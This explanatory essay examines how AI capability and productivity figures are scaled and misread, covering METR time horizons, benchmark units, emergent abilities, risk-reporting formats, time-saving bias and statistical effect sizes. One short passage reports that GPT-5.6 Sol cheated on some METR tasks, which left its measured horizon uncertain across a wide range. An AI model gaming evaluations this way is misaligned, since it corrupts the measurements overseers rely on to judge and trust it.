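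Elo differences have a clearer meaning because they predict how often each player will win. But the odds of winning don't necessarily measure skill. For example, a chess program that beats a grandmaster 1,000 times for every game it loses is not obviously 1,000 times as good at chess.

### Time horizons

METR tried to give ability a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve for each model:

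ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by b. Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.386/b), which is about 5 if b is 0.6. If b is the same for all models, both horizons double at the same rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people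 between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, so every doubling covers the same distance and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Its 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would be eightfold growth a year.

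The tasks have since become too easy to measure the models' time horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

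In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

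METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff thought that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

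### Does the trend survive errors in the human times?

A horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people it recruited mostly through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour. In one comparison, METR's own engineers solved problems from their codebase 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired testers. If the testers' times are five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long.

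The usual reply is that multiplying all the times by five moves the line up on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.

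Witkin answers that the errors aren't the same for every task. Specialists might speed up long tasks much more than short ones, which would make the true trend shallower. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for a related bias, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If, for example, true times are proportional to the measured times raised to the power 0.8, a seven-month doubling time becomes 8.75 months. Growth would be slower but still exponential, so Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust a stated number of hours but a weaker one to doubt that horizons are growing fast.

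A doubling may also mean more at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's method did, on all 12 of the paper's measures.

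Their ability estimates, rescaled but not converted to human time, look almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability score better than it tracks human time.

Hours on METR's tasks also differ from hours of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, a gap of about five doublings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

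### Compute saved, and the share of a human's gain

Compute has a true zero, so ratios of it make sense. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, which means it needed about 57% less compute.

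Being 2.3 times as efficient doesn't make its results 2.3 times as good. If every doubling of compute improves a result by the same amount, 2.3 times the efficiency improves it as much as 1.2 doublings would, which could be a large or a small improvement. The ratio is most useful to someone who pays for the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

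Epoch AI used a different scale in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. It reported the share of the human method's gain that each model achieved:

share of gain = (model's result − baseline) / (human result − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Adding the same number to every result, or multiplying every result by the same number, doesn't change this share, so a rubric's arbitrary zero doesn't affect it. But the share becomes unstable when the human gain is small, and it depends on the scale used to measure results. For example, if the baseline is 50% correct, the human method reaches 90% and the model's method reaches 70%, the model achieves 50% of the human gain in percentage points, 39% in log-odds and 32% in the logarithm of the error rate.

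The same caution applies to comparing the two models. Sol's share is 7.5 times Fable's, but both are far from the human result, and that gap matters more for judging whether AI can replace the researchers.

### Do benchmark scores have a unit?

A more general objection is that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Benchmark designers collect tasks and count the successes, so the number of points a given improvement adds depends on which tasks they happened to include.

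Imagine three models, released a year apart. The first solves only easy tasks, the second also solves medium ones and the third solves everything.

| Tasks in the benchmark | First model | Second model | Third model | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy, 20 medium, 40 hard | 40% | 60% | 100% | 20, then 40 points |
| 20 easy, 60 medium, 20 hard | 20% | 80% | 100% | 60, then 20 points |

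The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but progress speeds up on one and slows down on the other. Critics conclude that scores can rank models but that slopes, "jumps" and claims of being "halfway" to some goal mean little. For example, a model that solves half of a set of mathematics problems isn't halfway to replacing mathematicians.

Time horizons have a unit, hours, but critics doubt that it measures ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, the step between them would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which hardly anyone believes. One explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon would then be an equal step in difficulty, and exponential growth in hours would mean steady growth in ability.

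Defenders reply that some questions have a natural unit, such as the cost of errors or the compute a lab has to buy, so answering them doesn't require a universal scale of ability. They also argue that people can compare two improvements without any unit when one is much larger. For example, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was clearly larger than the improvement between two versions released a few months apart.

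A scale on which past progress forms a straight line is also useful for forecasting, because it gives predictions that can turn out wrong. In January 2026, Cotra used METR's trend to forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too low. Although the right number for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, her revision shows that the estimates in hours are informative.

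The objection holds for claims about being "halfway" and for jumps on a single benchmark. It is weaker against trends measured in hours or compute, as long as the conclusion is also about hours or compute rather than intelligence in general.

### Sudden abilities and smooth curves

An earlier dispute was about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

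Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. If an answer has ten tokens (the small pieces of text that language models write in) and all must be right, a model with accuracy p per token scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two harsh scoring rules. The researchers could also make image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

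Later work supports part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the models predicted text well enough, and then rose, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues (2024) examined why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. These scores depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers listed, as well as to the right one.

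One practical objection to partial credit is that someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with nine of ten digits correct, so for that person the jump is real. The smooth measure is still useful if it helps predict the jump.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

Even with perfect measurements, progress can appear to speed up, slow down or hold steady, depending on the scale used. The next table shows five invented models released at equal intervals. The log-odds of success on a four-hour task rise by 1.5 from each model to the next. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.75, which determines the models' time horizons.

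| Model | Log-odds on four-hour tasks | Score on four-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 5% | 15 minutes |
| B | −1.5 | 18% | 1 hour |
| C | 0 | 50% | 4 hours |
| D | 1.5 | 82% | 16 hours |
| E | 3 | 95% | 64 hours |

Progress is steady when measured in log-odds. In percentage points, it speeds up and then slows down, with gains of about 14, 32, 32 and 14. In hours, it keeps speeding up, but on METR's logarithmic axis it is steady. A newspaper could truthfully report either that model E brought the smallest gain in score or that it brought the largest gain in hours.

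The current debate about acceleration mostly uses an index that behaves like log-odds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

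"Twice as fast" here means twice the slope on the index. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, doubling the slope would shorten a doubling time of seven months to three and a half. This would more than triple the horizon's yearly growth factor, from 3.3 to 10.8.

The estimate also depends on which models the trend line includes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with no trend lines, with only public models, and with only the largest models. dprkay suspects that much of the apparent acceleration was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the acceleration, and dprkay's 1.63-fold increase in slope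 falls within METR's interval, so they disagree mainly about how much progress on this index has sped up.

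## How do the public and policymakers misread these figures?

People tend to find a relative change more impressive than the same change in percentage points, and they misjudge how much time an increase in speed saves. Researchers have measured both tendencies in experiments on health, driving and factory work rather than AI. News reports about AI also present results about a few people as claims about everyone, an error that changing the scale doesn't correct.

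### Relative changes seem larger

Suppose an osteoporosis drug lowers the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. The risk has fallen by 50% in relative terms and by 5 percentage points in absolute terms. This means 20 people must take the drug to prevent one fracture. Doctors call this the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction (1/0.05 = 20).

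*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, covers 35 studies of how people respond to the same numbers in different formats. Health professionals and members of the public responded similarly.

| Formats compared | Understanding | How large the effect seemed | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
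| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

Each figure is the gap between the average scores for the two formats, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Positive figures favour the format named first, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

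Relative reductions persuaded people more than absolute ones did (a standardized mean difference of 0.66), although people understood the two about equally well. If the persuasion scores follow a bell curve, a random person shown the relative figure would be more persuaded than a random person shown the absolute figure about 68% of the time.

The experiments can't show which format persuades people by the right amount, since that depends on whether the drug is worth taking. The review argues against giving only relative figures because, as a matter of logic, they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. For example, a drug might halve a 10% risk and double a 0.1% risk. Among 1,000 people, it would prevent 50 bad outcomes and cause one, even though the two ratios sound evenly matched. The review rates its evidence as moderate in quality, partly because none of the studies measured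 what people went on to do.

None of the 35 studies involved policymakers either. Fahey et al. did test decision-makers in 1995, by posting a questionnaire to 182 members of 13 English health authorities and similar bodies. They asked how willing the members would be to fund a breast-screening programme and a heart-rehabilitation programme, and presented the same research results in four formats. Both programmes scored significantly higher when the results appeared as relative risk reductions. The format made more difference for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer.

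Simple arithmetic may explain the last finding. This table uses invented figures for two programmes that each cut a risk by a quarter.

| | Common outcome | Rare outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without and with the programme | 20% and 15% | 0.4% and 0.3% |
| Relative risk reduction | 25% | 25% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| People who avoid the outcome | 80% rises to 85% | 99.6% rises to 99.7% |
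| Number needed to treat | 20 | 1,000 |

Only the relative reduction hides how rare the second outcome is. The respondents scored programmes on a questionnaire rather than spending a real budget, but their jobs included budget decisions.

The outcomes that worry AI policymakers most, such as a novice making a biological weapon, are rare, so the choice between relative and absolute figures probably matters a lot there. A company advertising an AI system's benefits and a campaigner warning of its dangers can both make their case sound stronger by quoting a ratio. In the Swedish screening trial, for instance, "29% more detected cancers" meant 1.4 more per 1,000 women, or one more for about every 700 women screened.

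### Why doubling the speed can save very little time

On a 10-mile journey, driving at 30 miles per hour instead of 20 saves 10 minutes, but driving at 60 instead of 50 saves only 2 (Peer and Gamliel, 2013, *Pace yourself*). People tend to underestimate the time saved by increasing a low speed and overestimate the time saved by increasing a high one, which psychologists call the time-saving bias.

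To test how people judge time savings, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked them questions that Jarrett (2008) reproduces in *We're useless at choosing between time-saving options*. One question was whether more time is saved over 100 km by driving at 50 km/h instead of 30 or at 130 instead of 60. Most people chose the second, but the first saves 80 minutes and the second saves 54. They seemed to be comparing the ratios of the speeds, which are 1.7 and 2.2.

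They made the same mistake about hospitals. Suppose one clinic can raise the number of patients each doctor treats per day from 5 to 11, and another from 4 to 8. Most people thought the first change would free more doctors for other work. But if each clinic treats 440 patients a day, the first would need 40 doctors instead of 88, freeing 48, and the second would need 55 instead of 110, freeing 55.

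People misread productivity figures in the same way. Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, told 29 students that one production line had gone from 40 to 60 units per month of labour. They then asked how fast a second line, which made 80, would have to become to save the same amount of labour on the same output. The right answer is 240, but the students' average answer was 107. When the second line started out slower than the first, the students overestimated the increase needed. Typical answers were off by about 50%.

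Twelve of the students reported comparing ratios, which gives an answer of 120, and ten reported comparing differences, which gives 100. So some people make the mistake of treating equal multiples of speed as equal savings in time, while others treat equal steps in speed that way.

The bias is also hard to remove. Svenson and colleagues had another group first estimate the savings from two successive improvements to a single line, so that they could notice that the second one saved less. Their errors shrank but did not disappear. In a much older experiment, Svenson trained people for two and a half hours a day for a week, and they still learned very slowly.

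Changing the unit may work better than training. In 2008 two researchers at Duke University described an "MPG illusion" in how Americans judge cars by miles per gallon. They asked 171 people how a town should replace part of its fleet to save the most fuel. Replacing 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with ones that got 19 would save about 14,000 gallons a year, while replacing 100 that got 34 with ones that got 44 would save under 7,000. Of the people who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose the better plan, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

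A speed ratio is like miles per gallon, and the time a task takes is like gallons per mile. Here is a task that takes 10 hours without AI, measured on both scales.

| Speed ratio with AI | Time the task takes | Time saved since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | |
| 2 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

On a 10-hour task, increasing the speedup from 1x to 2x saves five hours, while increasing it from 5x to 10x saves one. Someone who compares ratios would think these improvements equally useful, and someone who compares differences would think the second was five times as useful as the first. OpenAI's "100x faster" figure is an extreme case. On a task that takes an expert 404 minutes, the average for OpenAI's benchmark, a 100x speedup saves only four minutes more than a 50x speedup.

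The bias could lead a company to buy the wrong tool. Suppose its programmers and its writers each have a task that takes 10 hours without AI, and AI already makes the programmers 5 times as fast but doesn't help the writers. A new coding agent that doubled the programmers' current speed would save one hour, while a tool that made the writers 25% faster would save two. This assumes the company has a fixed amount of work to do.

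### From 16 developers to developers in general

METR's first trial found that 16 experienced developers took 19% more time on their own projects when they could use AI. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* claims in its headline that the tools are "actually slowing developers down". The subheading limits this to experienced developers, and the article repeats METR's warning that the trial was a snapshot of one setting. The business magazine Fortune wrote that the research challenged "the dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost", which is a broad conclusion to draw from 16 developers.

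These are overgeneralisations rather than errors of scale. Even if the result had been reported as 16% less speed, or as minutes with and without AI, readers would not have known whether it applied to a beginner, a new project or a newer model.

METR had worried about this kind of misreading. Many readers had taken its earlier research on time horizons as a claim about all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. METR expected people to share the developer trial's main chart without the paper, so it put as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of tasks. It considered using the paper's neutral title instead, but expected viewers to make up their own conclusion if the chart didn't state one.

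METR also considered giving the slowdown less prominence, since its staff suspected that other developers or later models would not show one. It decided against this because playing down the result would have misled people if METR was overestimating AI. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier results, which made it more important to report clearly. This seems the right decision, because an organisation that plays down surprising results will mislead the public whenever its expectations are wrong. As the headlines show, though, clear reporting has limits, because journalists write their own titles and can leave out the context on a chart.

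METR explained its wording without discussing whether readers would take "slows down" to mean more time or less speed. At least one publisher confused the two. The headline of Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) translates as "Writing code with AI lowers developer efficiency by 19%", but the text correctly gives a 19% increase in time. If efficiency means work per hour, it fell by 16%, and a 19% fall would mean 23% more time.

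The mistake is small here, but for a task that took twice as long, it would make a 50% fall in efficiency look like a 100% fall. The date of Sina's item is probably more misleading than its arithmetic. It appeared in July 2026, a year after the trial came out and five months after METR published newer results that pointed the other way.

### The "18% productivity boost"

People misread those newer results in the opposite way. According to a 2026 blog post, *METR's developer productivity research*, people claimed online that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not said.

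The 18% figure is the estimated time saving for the 10 developers who returned for the second trial. The estimate for the 47 new developers was only 4%. Anyone who reports 18% as the finding has picked the larger of two uncertain estimates, from the smaller group.

Reading 18% less time as an 18% productivity boost is a scale error that understates the gain. If productivity means work per hour, the boost is 22%. Even 22% would describe only speed. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they did, differed depending on whether they could use AI, and the times don't capture such differences.

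The blog post overcorrects slightly by saying that METR couldn't complete the experiment. METR distrusted its estimates but published them, called them "some evidence for speedup" and thought the true benefit was probably larger. "METR found an 18% boost" and "METR found that AI doesn't help" would be equally poor summaries.

Even careful writers mix up time and speed. Vonk (2026), in *What AI code costs you after it is written*, reports both trials, gives the intervals and repeats METR's warning about selection. But Vonk describes the returning developers as 18 percent faster, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, when these figures are METR's changes in time. A 38% reduction in time is a 61% increase in speed, so a reader who took "faster" to mean speed would badly underestimate the favourable end of the interval.

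METR's own wording makes this easy to do. It has written "a speedup of -18%", and its announcement of the second trial begins by calling the first result a "20% slowdown", saying only later that tasks took 19% longer. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes developers in the first trial as "20% slower". A 20% drop in speed would mean that tasks took 25% more time.

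The Birchtree blogger remembered seeing the first result everywhere but came across the February update only months later. Vonk also complains that the update rarely accompanies the 19% figure. Two bloggers' impressions are weak evidence about the press as a whole, but they fit what one would expect, since "AI slows developers down" is easier to repeat than "we no longer trust our measurement."

### A multiple without its baseline

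In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. The headline of EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the multiple but not the earlier pace. The figure means only that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. A hurried reader could take it to mean that Anthropic's models had become 1.9 times as capable, or that AI had made its researchers 1.9 times as productive.

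EconoTimes warns directly below the headline that the evidence about the cause is not decisive and that METR's broader estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. A multiple of 1.1 would mean that progress had sped up by 10%, which few newspapers would report.

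AI assistance also accounts for only about 80% of the current 1.9-fold acceleration, according to a tentative METR estimate reported by Lorica. That share could refer to more than one scale. If it means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. If it means 80% of the log-ratio, the figure would be 1.67. The choice hardly matters here, but for a tenfold acceleration the two figures would be 8.2 and 6.3.

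There seems to be no documented case of a legislature or regulator relying on an AI uplift figure stated as a multiple without its baseline. One could easily arise, because some AI companies and researchers want to define danger thresholds as multiples. So far, the direct evidence that a number's format sways officials comes from health funding.

### "Over a year" of progress in eight weeks

Some effect sizes mean little to most people, so researchers translate them into familiar units. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports a randomised trial of its Gemini tutor. Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used the tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which Google DeepMind described as over a year of typical progress.

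The gain sounds negligible when described as a quarter of a standard deviation but revolutionary when described as a year of progress in eight weeks. Describing it as a change in percentile rank makes it sound somewhere in between. If scores follow a bell curve and classmates' scores stay the same, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to just above the 60th, past about 10 of every 100 classmates.

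To get a figure in years, one divides the gain by the amount students typically improve in a year:

years of progress = gain in standard deviations / typical yearly gain in standard deviations

The answer depends heavily on the divisor, as these invented yearly gains show.

| Typical gain in a year | What a gain of 0.26 equals |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 2.6 years |
| 0.2 | 1.3 years |
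| 0.4 | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 4 months |

"Over a year" is right only if students typically gain less than 0.26 standard deviations a year. The less they normally learn, the more years the same improvement is worth, just as a low success rate without AI makes a gain look large as a ratio. A parent or minister in Sierra Leone may still reasonably want the figure in years, because it compares the tutor with what schools there usually achieve. But it would be a mistake to rank tutors from different countries this way, because a tutor tested where students learn quickly would need a much larger effect to produce the same number of years.

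An effect size in standard deviations also depends on how much scores vary within the group, because the gain is divided by the standard deviation. If a tutor adds 5 marks to everyone's score, the effect is 0.25 standard deviations in a group whose marks have a standard deviation of 20, but the same 5 marks are 0.5 standard deviations in a more uniform group whose standard deviation is 10.

Readers may also draw conclusions from familiar units that the original number doesn't support. They may take a year's worth of improvement on a test to mean that the students have covered the next year's lessons, or that using the tutor for a full year would produce six years of progress. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and the gains might slow down or fade. The choice of unit encourages these overgeneralisations, because few people would think of multiplying 0.26 standard deviations by six and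 a half.

Stronger students gained the most, so a weaker student may have gained much less than the average. Converting the average into years, percentiles or marks would not show this. A government that bought the tutor to help students who had fallen behind would need separate results for those students.

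## What do statisticians and economists recommend?

Almost all guidance on reporting results, whatever the field, recommends publishing the result for each group and an interval for the effect. Anyone who knows that 10% of patients break a hip without a drug and 5% with it can calculate the difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio. Fields disagree about which effect size to report beside the raw results, largely because they use effect sizes for different purposes.

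### Absolute and relative effects in medicine

Many medical journals expect authors to follow CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for trial reports. Item 17b of the 2010 version recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect size for yes-or-no outcomes. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) moves this into item 26 and drops the word "recommended", so every report of a trial with a yes-or-no outcome should now give both. Item 26 also includes each group's result, the number of participants it is based on and an interval for the effect.

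An expanded version of the 2025 checklist applies the same rule to the time until an event, such as death or recovery. For other measurements, it lists only each group's average and an effect size such as the difference in means. An AI trial that followed the checklist could report minutes saved without any ratio. If some people run out of time, as in the CORE-Bench trial, finishing becomes an event that may never happen, and the rule for time until an event would apply.

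According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of CONSORT, relative effects are generally more stable than absolute effects across groups with different baseline risks, so they generalize better to new patients. But when an outcome is rare, a relative effect reported alone can make a treatment look better than it is.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* uses a trial of early versus delayed treatment for premature babies to show how to report an effect in both relative and absolute terms. Of the babies treated early, 31.9% (429 of 1,344) died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of delivery, compared with 38.2% (514 of 1,346) of the delayed group. The risk ratio is 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and the risk difference is −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7).

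Another of its examples of good reporting includes the raw counts but gives only odds ratios as effect sizes. A year after surgery, 31% of patients with usual care had moderate to severe pain, compared with 16% of those with an exercise programme, and the adjusted odds ratio was 2.41. Readers have to calculate the 15-point difference themselves. They could also easily think pain was 2.41 times as common with usual care, when it was 1.9 times as common.

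The rule to give both effects has wide support, but few trials follow it. Reviews have put the share at 8% to 20%, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found both effects, with intervals, in 8% of trials. It argues that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it, because each group's rate and one effect size of either kind arguably give complete information. That is reasonable for a simple trial, but less so when researchers adjust for differences between the groups, because readers can't calculate an adjusted difference from the raw counts.

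### The dispute over odds ratios

CONSORT does not specify whether the relative effect should be a risk ratio or an odds ratio. According to Cummings in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, the main convenience of odds ratios is that, unlike risk ratios, they are symmetrical between successes and failures, as in the Swedish screening trial.

In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) called for clinical researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They believe odds ratios are "portable", meaning that an odds ratio measured in one group also holds in a group with a different baseline.

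Xiao, Chen and colleagues replied in *Controversy and Debate* that Doi and colleagues had not justified this assumption. Xiao (2021) calls the argument circular because it starts from a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that the odds ratio is portable in that model. Xiao and colleagues also examine how odds ratios and risk ratios vary with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses (studies that combine several trials' results), and dispute that odds ratios are portable in practice.

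Chance can produce some of that variation. If a control group happens to have unusually few successes, the measured baseline is too low and the treatment looks better than it is, even if the true odds ratio is the same everywhere. We therefore can't tell from the data exactly how much true odds ratios vary, but assuming a constant odds ratio still requires evidence in each application.

Critics also object that readers mistake odds ratios for risk ratios. In *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), Doi and colleagues answer that the two measure different things and that the numerical gap matters only if someone confuses the two. But people often do. The claim of "4.16× more accurate" in the computer-based biology study almost certainly comes from reading the study's own odds ratio as a risk ratio.

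A less familiar problem is that an odds ratio can change when researchers adjust for other variables, even if the groups are perfectly balanced. Suppose half the people in each group of a trial are novices and half are experts.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5 | 9 |
| Experts | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9 |
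| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 for novices and 9 for experts, but only 5.4 for everyone together. The overall risk ratio, by contrast, lies between the two groups' risk ratios. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. Logistic regression, the usual method for estimating odds ratios, would give 5.4 without a variable for expertise and 9 with one. Both are correct, but the 9 compares people of equal expertise, while the 5.4 compares the whole treatment and control groups. Two trials with identical results could therefore report different odds ratios because they adjusted for different variables.

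The odds ratio is useful inside a statistical model because a model that uses it never predicts a success rate above 100%, but it is a poor headline figure. Researchers can fit a logistic regression, which uses the odds ratio, then predict each participant's chance of success with and without AI and average the predictions for each condition. Here the averages would be 70% with AI and 30% without, and researchers could report the difference and the risk ratio.

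### Log changes in economics

Economists use log changes for growth rates because log changes are the only measure of relative change that adds up over successive years. They also use them in a common type of price index, which averages the log changes in individual prices, weighting each by its share of spending. Yet economists such as Santos Silva and Tenreyro warn against regressions on logarithms.

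These positions are compatible because they concern different uses of logarithms. A growth rate is the logarithm of the ratio between two totals, such as national income in two years, and it converts back to a percentage. A log regression averages the logarithms of individual results, so it can show no effect even when total hours change.

### Chen and Roth on zeros

Logarithms cause another problem when some results are zero, because zero has no logarithm. A trial of AI could produce zeros if AI does some tasks without any human work, or if some programs contain no bugs. Researchers often add 1 to every result before taking the logarithm. Others use the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like the logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero.

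The economists Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth (2024) showed in *Logs with Zeros?* that both fixes can give almost any answer when a treatment changes how many results are zero, because the estimated effect then depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose every task takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI, 20% of tasks need no human time, but the other 80% take 90 minutes because people have to correct the AI's work. The average time rises from 60 minutes to 72. This table shows the average of ln(1 + time) with time measured in three different units.

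| Unit | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Read as a percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.693 | 0.733 | +0.040 | +4% |
| Minutes | 4.111 | 3.609 | −0.502 | −39% |
| Seconds | 8.189 | 6.875 | −1.314 | −73% |

AI appears to add 4% to the time if researchers measure it in hours, but to save 73% if they measure it in seconds. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every time by 60, which adds about ln(60), or 4.1, to the logarithm of each positive time but leaves the zeros at zero. AI reduces the share of positive times by 20 percentage points, so the switch moves the estimated effect by about −0.2 × 4.1, or −0.82, and ever smaller units would keep moving it in the same direction without limit.

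The problem can't be solved with a cleverer formula, because a fall from 60 minutes to zero has no definite size on a log scale. Chen and Roth prove that, when results can be zero, no measure has all three of these properties: it averages the effects on individual tasks, it doesn't depend on the unit, and a trial's data are enough to estimate it. They suggest several alternatives, each of which gives up something:

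- Report the ratio of means, which Poisson regression can estimate. In the example, the average time rises by 20%. This doesn't depend on the unit, but it isn't an average of proportional effects on individual tasks.
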